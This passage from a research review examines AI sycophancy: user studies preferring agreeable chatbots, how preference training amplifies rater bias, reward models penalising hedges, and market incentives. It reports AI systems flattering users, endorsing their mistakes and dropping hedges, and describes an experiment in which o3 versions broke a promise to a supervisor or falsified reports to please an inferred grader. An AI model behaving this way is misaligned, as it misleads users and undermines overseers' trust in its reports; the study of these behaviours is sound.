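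People who chose the agreeable assistant tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what kinds of support they wanted, and they valued understanding and reassurance much more from friends and family than from an AI system. What people say they want from an assistant may therefore not reliably predict which one they will choose.

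The appeal of sycophantic answers lasted throughout a three-week study with 1,364 participants. Those in the AI groups held up to 12 conversations with one version of the assistant, mostly about possibly unwise things they were doing or considering. Users of the sycophantic version kept rating it more helpful and understanding than users of the neutral version rated theirs, and they felt more understood as the weeks passed. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

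Even so, 227 of the 500 people who could choose picked the neutral or the challenging version, so a sizeable minority seems to want something other than agreement. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, compared a validating and a challenging chatbot with an ordinary one, a popular model with no special instructions. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean commentary on the experiment, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of the three. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more and wrote longer replies that developed their own thinking further. The ordinary chatbot had much the same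 effects as the validating one.

Each participant used only one chatbot and never faced a choice between learning and comfort, so the experiment doesn't show that people knowingly give up one for the other.

### Whether users want more agreement than they get

Conlon and Schwardmann found that users did not want a still more agreeable assistant, although the evidence above might lead a developer to expect that one would win users.

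The study's 1,510 participants each worked through ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing an investment or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated an ordinary assistant, and the other had an extra instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The ordinary version was already slanted, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased that to 77%.

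Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly worse, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, from a base of about 65%. That difference is statistically weak, but asking for a chatbot is closer to a customer's decision than rating one, because the answer determined which chatbot a random 1% of participants got. The choice of model had a larger effect, with participants 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

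The lack of information may have bothered people more than the encouragement did. The more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer objective facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, gave that answer less often.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested the models companies were supplying. They sent 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to the 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the boosted version. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024, with an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year. The test covered only first replies, before any user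 had pushed back.

### How both sets of results can hold

The experiments compared different amounts of agreement.

| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Subject | Which users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemns the user's actions | Endorses them | Personal conflicts | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Ordinary reply without the validation | Supports the user's views | Personal advice | More agreeable |
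| Hall and Hart | Challenges the user | Validates the user | Relationship problems | More agreeable |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Imitates an ordinary assistant | Strengthens the user's leaning | Economic decisions | Less agreeable, slightly |

All four results are consistent with people liking an assistant more as it becomes more agreeable, up to a point, and less beyond it. Economists call such a peak a bliss point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to it. They say that their participants disliked additional sycophancy, not sycophancy as such, and they did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Ibrahim and colleagues in effect did, and most of their participants preferred the sycophantic version. Hall and Hart's ordinary and validating chatbots were about equally popular, as one would expect near a peak.

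Another possible explanation is the subject matter. Someone who has fallen out with a sister may want support, while someone estimating a tax bill wants an accurate figure. Participants in the 30 tasks asked for the chatbot's help more often when there was a correct answer and less often when the decision was a moral one. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to test several levels of agreement on the same subject. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a similar experiment that researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are running. They vary how far an answer shifts towards the user's belief and how flattering its tone is, then measure how much people's opinions change.

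The flat trend across the 102 models shows that companies are not making their models steadily more sycophantic. This is less reassuring if the bliss point explanation is right, because companies may have already found the level of sycophancy that users like best, and commercial pressure would then keep it there. Data from these models cannot show what would happen to a company that reduced agreement well below today's level.

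### When users notice the flattery

People seem to like agreement best when they do not recognise it as flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) had 224 people talk to a chatbot that either complimented them or stayed neutral, and that either moved towards their position or kept its own. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports that participants grew sceptical when the chatbot both complimented them and moved towards their position. Without the compliments, they were much less likely to notice the change of position, and it made the chatbot seem more authentic to many of them.

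A developer that used this evidence only to win approval would make its assistant compliment users less but agree with them just as much. That could reduce complaints about flattery but do little for users' judgement, because the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did in Conlon and Schwardmann's data.

Agreement is also hard to notice because it can look like evidence. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Suppose someone guesses "numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. The person becomes more confident because the new sequence fits their guess, but it also fits the true rule, so it doesn't help them tell the two apart.

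The problem does not depend on any bias in the user. Let h be a possible rule and d a new example. A rational person updates by

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h),

which leads towards the truth if the examples come from the real rule. A sycophantic assistant instead draws its examples from p(d | h\*), where h\* is the user's own guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that if users don't realise this, their beliefs on average end up exactly where they started, although each individual becomes more and more certain of the guess they happened to make.

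In the experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random sequences of even numbers found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to GPT-5.1 with no instruction to agree. Without that instruction, the chatbot still raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. Someone who became more confident without finding the rule could still honestly report a productive conversation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, the ordinary chatbot made answers on objective tasks somewhat more accurate, so increased confidence is not always misplaced.

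#### Users who object

Some users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people had tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, or by asking a rival such as Claude or Gemini the same question. Others noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer whenever they rephrased a question.

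Their reactions ranged from irritation to distress. One user learned to skip the opening compliments. Another abandoned a project after deciding that the assistant's confidence in it was flattery, and no longer knew what to believe. Many wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and some switched to a competitor or stopped asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

Other users wanted the validation. People who were isolated or recovering from trauma described it as support they could not get elsewhere. By the study's count of emotional vocabulary, positive discussions of sycophantic behaviour were about as common as negative ones (9.96% and 9.46%). Counting words is a crude way to measure opinion, and people who post about flattery on a ChatGPT forum are not typical users. The study therefore shows that users who notice flattery can lose trust in a developer and sometimes leave,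 but not how often this happens. Objections can reach a company when many users raise them at once. LaMontagne recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users noticed how agreeable it had become.

### Hedged answers

Users who prefer agreeable answers may not also prefer confident ones. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, feeling understood helped explain why people became more inclined to seek the sycophantic assistant's advice, but increased certainty did not. A preference for confident wording therefore needs separate evidence, and most existing evidence concerns answers to questions, where hedges express the assistant's doubt rather than the user's.

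Kim, Liao and colleagues ran an early test of hedged answers in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

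The hedge made the product more useful but made people think less of it. A company would keep the phrase if it judged its assistant by how many questions users answered correctly, but would remove it if it judged the assistant by how much users trusted it.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

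Both experiments show that readers pay attention to hedges, but neither shows that readers can tell when one is missing.

A conversational manner can increase trust too. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot made people less wary of machine-generated information, even when the information was badly wrong. Sundar attributes this to conversational answers seeming to address the user's particular question. However, the finding is about conversational manner rather than confidence, since a chatbot can be chatty and still sound tentative.

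Trusting an answer is also different from preferring the assistant that gave it. People might trust a hedged answer less but still value an assistant that admits doubt, particularly after a confident one has misled them. An experiment by Naveed and Fain suggests otherwise, since users were less satisfied with an assistant told to put accuracy first. But such an assistant may contradict people as well as hedge, so their dissatisfaction can't be attributed to hedging alone.

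### Smooth edits and faithful ones

Research on grammar correction comes closer to the situation of an author with a draft. For years, developers judged correction software against minimal edits, which fix the errors and leave everything else alone. *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) compared minimal edits of English learners' sentences with fluency edits, which rewrite a sentence until it sounds natural to a native speaker. Raters preferred the fluency edits, and the paper argued that the field should aim for native fluency instead of correcting small, labelled errors.

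There is a good case for editing for fluency, since a sentence can be grammatical and still sound wrong, and a learner who asks for help usually wants to sound natural. But the raters had not written the sentences, so they couldn't know whether the writer would accept a change. They could only judge which version read better and compare its apparent meaning with the original's. Fluency edits also give the editor more freedom to replace words, and so more chances to lose a hedge. The study did not set out to test whether raters would still prefer the smoother version if it claimed more than the original.

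When Röttger and colleagues asked the writers themselves, they mostly chose the AI version of their opinion over their own. But the AI paragraphs also differed in clarity and amount of information, so the choice does not show whether the writers wanted the added confidence. The satisfaction of the essay writers in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues does not show this either.

The most direct test is therefore still missing. It would offer writers edits of their own sentences containing hedges they meant, separately varying whether the hedge stays and how smoothly the sentence reads. For the sentence about hospital stays, two versions might be fluent, one with "may" and one without, and two more might make the same contrast in plainer prose. The writers' choices would show how much fluency they will give up to keep a hedge, or whether they would drop it even when the sentence reads just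 as smoothly with it.

The researchers should then highlight the missing word and ask again. If authors switch back to the faithful version, they hadn't noticed the change, and they would want an assistant to flag dropped hedges. If they keep the bolder version, at least some of what the previous studies counted as distortion is what authors want, and their readers are the ones with reason to complain.

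## How does user approval shape what a model learns?

Preference training can turn a mild preference among raters into something a model does almost every time. The mathematics is the same whether raters like praise, agreement or the absence of a hedge, and whatever their reasons. Studies of real ratings have found a weak preference for agreement and a mild dislike of hedges, but almost none looked at edited text.

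### From choices to scores

The basic method has changed little since *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which people picked the best of four outputs and a reward model learned to predict their choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to the same request. Each ranking is equivalent to a set of choices between pairs of answers.

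Take the hedged reply A and the unhedged reply B to the researcher's sentence about hospital stays. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each reply a score, r, and links the scores to the raters' choices:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly, and only the difference between the scores matters. Turning the formula round gives the difference that fits a given split:

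r_B − r_A = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the unhedged reply B. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The reward model is usually a language model altered to produce a number instead of text. Training adjusts it until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. It then scores replies that no rater has seen, so it has to generalise from whatever distinguished the replies raters preferred, such as length, tone or the absence of "may". A rater who chose B for its rhythm raises B's score as much as one who chose it because the finding sounded important.

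### Optimising with a penalty

The developer next trains the assistant to produce replies that score highly. A model that chased the score without restraint would find and exploit the reward model's errors, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β is the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). With only two replies to choose from, that becomes

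new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

Suppose the assistant began at even odds between A and B, and β is 0.1. The odds of B become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant now produces the unhedged rewrite about 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the hedged version. The shift raises the average reward by about 0.20 and adds a penalty of only about 0.06.

The amplification comes from the light penalty. With β at 1, the assistant would produce B 60% of the time, as often as raters chose it. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, since its effect depends on the scale of the scores, which developers often adjust. The result also depends on how the assistant behaved before training. An assistant that dropped the hedges 1% of the time before training would do so 37% of the time afterwards.

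Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the paired choices, a method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) classifies both approaches as preference fine-tuning. The direct method is derived from the same exact solution, so the calculation also applies to it, though real training only approximates that solution with either method.

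### How many raters have to check

The 60% could be an average over two kinds of rater. Suppose a share c of them check every rewrite for changes in meaning and always reject one that has dropped a hedge. The others consider only which version reads better, and 70% of them choose B. The overall share preferring B is then 0.7 × (1 − c). Most raters prefer the faithful version when this share is below half, which requires c to exceed 2/7, or about 29%.

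The last column below applies the same training as before, with even starting odds and β at 0.1.

| Raters who check | Raters who prefer the unhedged rewrite | Unhedged rewrites after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 7 | 60% | 98% |
| 1 in 4 | 52.5% | 73% |
| 2 in 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 3 | 46.7% | 21% |
| 2 in 5 | 42% | 4% |

The original example therefore shows what happens when one rater in seven checks. Those raters barely change the result, but raising the share who check from a quarter to two-fifths nearly eliminates the unhedged rewrites.

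A minority of careful raters can decide the outcome here, but this result optimistically assumes that they catch every dropped hedge. If they miss half of them, and vote like everyone else when they do, 57% of raters have to check to get the same outcome. The reward model must also learn what the checkers objected to, and a mismatch between two texts is probably harder to learn than a feature of one text, such as a pleasing rhythm.

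Strong objections to a few rewrites can also help. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the kind of answer a reward model favors on average depends on the mean of ln[P / (1 − P)] across pairs of answers to a prompt. Suppose P is the share of raters who prefer an unhedged rewrite to a hedged one. It might be 60% in nine pairs but only 1% in a tenth, because the unhedged version there is so misleading. The mean is then slightly negative, so the reward model would on average score the hedged rewrites higher. Shapira and colleagues derived this result for agreement with false beliefs, but the same algebra applies to hedges.

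### What raters have taught models about agreement

The best-known evidence on whether raters reward agreement comes from researchers at Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of ratings and had GPT-4 compare them on 23 features, including truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

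Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the user's mistake above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the most plausible misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. These raters were not the people who held the mistaken belief, and they couldn't look anything up. When they chose the wrong answer, they probably did so because it convinced them, not because it flattered them.

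Using this reward model had mixed effects. As Claude 2's training went on, it increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to suit the user's opinion of it, and it more often repeated users' mistakes. However, when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was already present before this stage of training.

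Shapira and colleagues suggest that such results are mixed because the same reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what people ask. They gave public reward models questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer, along with 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the top-scoring answer from larger and larger samples made an assistant more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

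#### When agreement is appropriate

Older studies often did not separate agreeing with someone who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with someone who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, separated the two for three collections of human ratings in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They subtracted how often the preferred answer was the less agreeable one from how often it was the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

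In the Anthropic data, the margin was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 3.4 when they had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, so raters there mostly rewarded deserved agreement. But on those invalid claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for whichever answer they like, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that human ratings teach models to flatter. The raters' role and instructions seem to matter a good deal.

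Even a weak preference can have a large effect. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the Anthropic data, almost the same as in the invented example. If the answers differed in no other way, training with β at 0.1 would make the assistant choose the agreeable one about 97% of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these ratings, so the true effect could be much smaller.

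Models that imitate raters can introduce the same bias. The Meta researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with 20 sets of instructions like this, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% after training with instructions that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause problems. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

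The largest effect in the study came from adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, which involved no training. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A developer could therefore correct the ratings used in training and still make an assistant more sycophantic by giving it a memory of the user.

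### What raters have taught models about hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how a reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, scores replies that express certainty or doubt. The replies answered questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

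The ratings behind that reward model showed a similar but much milder pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters disliked doubt but didn't especially like emphatic certainty. If the same preferences apply to edits, they favour rewrites like reply B, since deleting a hedge usually leaves a plain statement.

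The reward model seems to have exaggerated the raters' dislike. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged replies would mean that raters chose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but Zhou and colleagues found that hedged text was preferred only 9% less often. Alternatively, these short replies may have been unlike anything in the model's training data.

Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant one. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged one, although the hedged one is less misleading.

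Fein and colleagues also tested agreement, using questions that each reward model could otherwise get right. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. A simple adjustment to the models' internal activity greatly reduced the penalty for hedging, but a similar adjustment could not reduce wrong agreement without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fixing one fault in a reward model may therefore leave the other in place, which is further reason to treat them separately.

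Both studies concern an assistant's doubt about its own answer. A reward model that penalizes "I'm not sure" might not penalize a "may" that the user wrote and asked the assistant to keep. One of the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined contains ratings of summaries, a task closer to rewriting, but their main figures combine it with the others. Researchers could easily test whether the penalty carries over to rewriting by giving public reward models a few hundred hedged sentences, each with a faithful and an unhedged rewrite, and comparing the scores.

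### Models that learn what their grader wants

A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this in OpenAI's o3. They used versions saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

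The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

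A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test involving falsified reports gave similar results, as did tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, where late versions tended to follow the grader's supposed preference over users' preferences. The trend was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

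This evidence suggests another way that hedges could disappear. An assistant that had learned to follow its grader might cut a "may" because it had inferred that graders like bold prose, even after the developer had hired raters who check. Nobody has tested this with editing. The existing evidence doesn't involve flattery or lost hedges, and the tendency to follow the grader grew during training meant to improve capability rather than to please customers.

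### Paid raters, thumbs-up and return visits

Developers can learn what people approve of from paid raters, users' reactions and whether users come back. These signals differ in how closely they are tied to a company's income.

Ratings by paid workers are the least commercial kind of feedback. The workers follow written guidelines and earn the same whether or not customers return, and a university could collect the same ratings. A company can still write its commercial aims into the guidelines.

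User approval, such as a thumbs-up, becomes a commercial signal when a company chooses it because it predicts sales or use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that paid raters may not share real users' priorities, and describe training a model on the heart emojis that people attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. When the share of replies with hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

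In a live test, the version that gave the most weight to heart reactions received 28% more of them. Its tone became more positive and "bubbly", but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Pushing too hard for hearts could produce replies that ended "Bye! Sending Love!". These results concern warmth and approval and do not show whether the model changed what users meant, although hearts were relatively common in conversations about personal writing. OpenAI also used thumbs-up data to train the 2025 GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

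Return visits are the most directly commercial signal, since they bring in subscriptions or advertising. They are also hard to train on, because they come days later and depend on much more than one reply. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also distinguish ratings of single answers from usage-based pricing and retention targets, and argue that these business incentives reinforce the short-term bias already in the ratings. They do not measure this effect, and people also return to tools because they are useful.

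Paid raters have the most potential to catch lost hedges, because a developer can instruct them to compare the rewrite with its source. A user who taps a heart probably hasn't made that comparison, and a user's return visit is almost no evidence of whether a rewrite dropped a "may".

### Bias without a profit motive

Money does not appear in the formulas, so a charity that trained its assistant on the same 60–40 ratings, with the same penalty, would get the same 98%. Its raters could be short of time, dislike expressions of doubt or share the user's misconception, just as a company's could. Checking a rewrite against its source takes longer than picking whichever rewrite reads better, so a poor charity might check less than a rich company.

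There is some evidence that this happens. OpenAssistant had no product to sell, yet its reward model penalised hedges. Fein and colleagues found that a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, favoured users' wrong suggestions 58% of the time. The OpenAssistant evidence is weaker because its reward model learned partly from ratings collected by OpenAI and Anthropic, although those ratings recorded which answer someone preferred rather than which one made money.

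A profit motive could still explain why a company leaves a known bias in place, or chooses hearts over meaning checks. An experiment to separate the two explanations has to deal with a complication, which is that customers are usually also the authors of the text they are judging. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do. Authors with no commercial tie to the product therefore need a group of their own. Researchers could take one model and one set of carefully hedged drafts, and train four copies with equal amounts of feedback and the same penalty, using:

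- choices between two edits by paid strangers;
- choices between two edits by paid authors of the drafts;
- thumbs-up from customers who wrote the drafts;
- whether those customers came back.

They would then count dropped hedges and undeserved praise separately. If the copies trained on paid raters' choices dropped as many hedges as the copies trained on customers' behaviour, biased ratings would be enough to explain the fault. If the copy trained on return visits dropped many more, the commercial signal would be making the fault worse. A fifth copy, trained by paid raters who had to check each edit against its source, would show how much of the problem careful rating can remove.

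The researchers could also test the company's own decisions by showing product teams the results for all five copies and asking each team which copy it would release. They could pay some teams according to return visits and others according to meaning checks. If the teams paid for return visits more often chose a copy they knew dropped hedges, the profit motive would be preserving the bias, whether or not it had created it.

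## Why might competition fail to reward faithfulness?

Competition rewards quality that customers can see and want. Economists have several explanations for why it might not reward an assistant that keeps an author's hedges or gives an honest verdict. There are also serious arguments that it will. The disagreement is mostly about facts about users that nobody has measured.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

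Shoppers can judge clothes by inspecting them before paying and wine by drinking it. Car repairs are harder to judge. The mechanic who sells the repair also decides what the car needs, and an owner whose car now runs still doesn't know whether it needed all the new parts. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence good" for such products in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate the earlier paper's argument that sellers keep prescribing unnecessary work even when they compete. Their own model of two rival repair shops has no equilibrium without fraud, but it assumes that customers ignore which shop is which, so neither shop can profit from a good reputation.

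Editing differs from car repair in what the buyer knows. A car owner doesn't know what repair to ask for but can tell whether the car runs. The researcher with the sentence about hospital stays knows she wants better prose that makes the same claim, but may not know whether she got it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that economists use the term "credence goods" for both situations. Organic food is a standard example of the second, since shoppers know they want it but can't taste whether they have it. Summaries fit this description better than short edits do. Short edits are closer to wine, which buyers can judge by tasting, because comparing two versions of a sentence takes seconds.

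The seller's motive is also different. A mechanic earns more by replacing parts unnecessarily, but a developer that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra when its assistant drops a hedge such as "may". The developer is instead tempted to save money by not checking for dropped hedges. A developer that has never measured them may not know how many its assistant drops, whereas the mechanic knows the parts were unnecessary.

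Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people trade in 16 versions of a laboratory market for credence goods. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient when sellers were free to supply inadequate treatment, because they often supplied it. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. A liability rule, which required sellers to supply treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem, did improve efficiency. Dulleck and colleagues contrast these results with earlier experiments on goods whose quality buyers discover after purchase, in which reputation helped and competition helped even more.

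The contrast suggests that the market is more likely to punish the loss of hedges if authors eventually notice it. But noticing may not be enough. Buyers in the 2011 experiment found out when a treatment had failed, and reputation still had little effect.

Cheaper checking is not guaranteed to help users either. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) presents a model in which buyers of credence goods benefit most when checking the expert's advice has an intermediate cost. They gain nothing when checking is prohibitively expensive. They also gain nothing when it is free, because the expert then sets prices that capture the whole benefit. This result matters less for assistants if rivals keep subscription prices down.

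### Rewards for what can be measured

Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) turned this worry into a general theory of jobs with several tasks.

Suppose a worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, and earns

pay = fixed wage + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂.

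Suppose a worker finds an hour on either of two tasks equally burdensome, but earns a₁ for an hour on the first and a₂ for an hour on the second. The worker will neglect whichever task pays less. When the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may then be a fixed wage, which makes sense if people will do some of both tasks without a bonus.

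If subscribers renew because the prose reads well and rarely because the assistant kept a hedge, the developer puts engineers' time, training data and computing power into fluency. The same applies to flattery when renewals depend on how pleasant the feedback was and not on whether it was right. A customer who can cancel every month pays something like a bonus, while an institution with a long contract pays something closer to a fixed wage.

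The argument assumes that phrasing a sentence well and preserving its meaning compete for the same resources. It fails if improving one also improves the other, as it would if understanding a sentence better helped a model do both. The evidence is mixed, since Belem and colleagues found that larger models did better in the Claude family but not in the GPT family.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer can't divide fluency and faithfulness between two models this way, because the same sentence must have both, but it can have one model edit and a second check the edit for faithfulness.

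### Agreeing with the evaluator

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why employees agree with their bosses when pay depends on the boss's opinion of their work. In the basic set-up, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some number, and an employee can get a good estimate by working hard. The boss has only a rougher estimate, but if nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's report only against that rougher estimate.

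An employee who can guess the boss's estimate then has a reason to shift their own report towards it. If the employee's research suggests a project will cost £60 million and the boss expects £80 million, a report of £70 million will look more competent than an honest report of £60 million. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest.

The model fits sycophancy well. Users often judge an answer by how well it matches their own opinion, which they have often just typed into the conversation. The pressure to agree should be strongest where users never learn whether the answer was right. For example, they can eventually check a tax estimate against the tax bill, but they have no comparable way to check praise for a poem.

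The yes-men model has the opposite implication for editing. An author is the authority on what they meant, so an assistant rewarded for matching the author's view of the meaning would keep every hedge. The model therefore gives a reason to expect flattery but not lost hedges. Hedges would disappear for some other reason, such as the author never comparing the edit with the original.

### Harm to readers

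An author who notices that an assistant has strengthened a claim may be glad of it. Suppose a bolder press release is worth £20 to its author and costs each of 500 readers 10p in bad decisions. The readers lose £50 in total, but none of them is the developer's customer. An assistant that kept the author's original "may" would save them £50, but its developer might lose the author's subscription.

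Better detection doesn't solve this problem, because the author already knows the claim is exaggerated. Strictly speaking, the assistant is no longer being unfaithful once the author has knowingly adopted the bolder claim. Some authors don't look closely, partly because they have little to lose from an exaggeration they never noticed.

Flattery can also harm people outside the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to a chatbot that agreed with them were less willing to make amends after a quarrel. The other person in the quarrel had no say in which chatbot was used.

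Overstatement does harm some authors. A radiologist who overstates a diagnosis or a law firm that overstates a precedent may be held responsible. Readers who cannot tell faithful texts from inflated ones may also start to doubt all of them, including those by careful authors. Careful authors as a group therefore have a reason to want faithful tools, but no one author can restore readers' trust by subscribing to one.

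### Agreement as a way to avoid checks

According to Cheng and Reshidi, a company might prefer agreement even if users didn't reward it, because it wants to hide that its assistant is less reliable on the user's topic than advertised.

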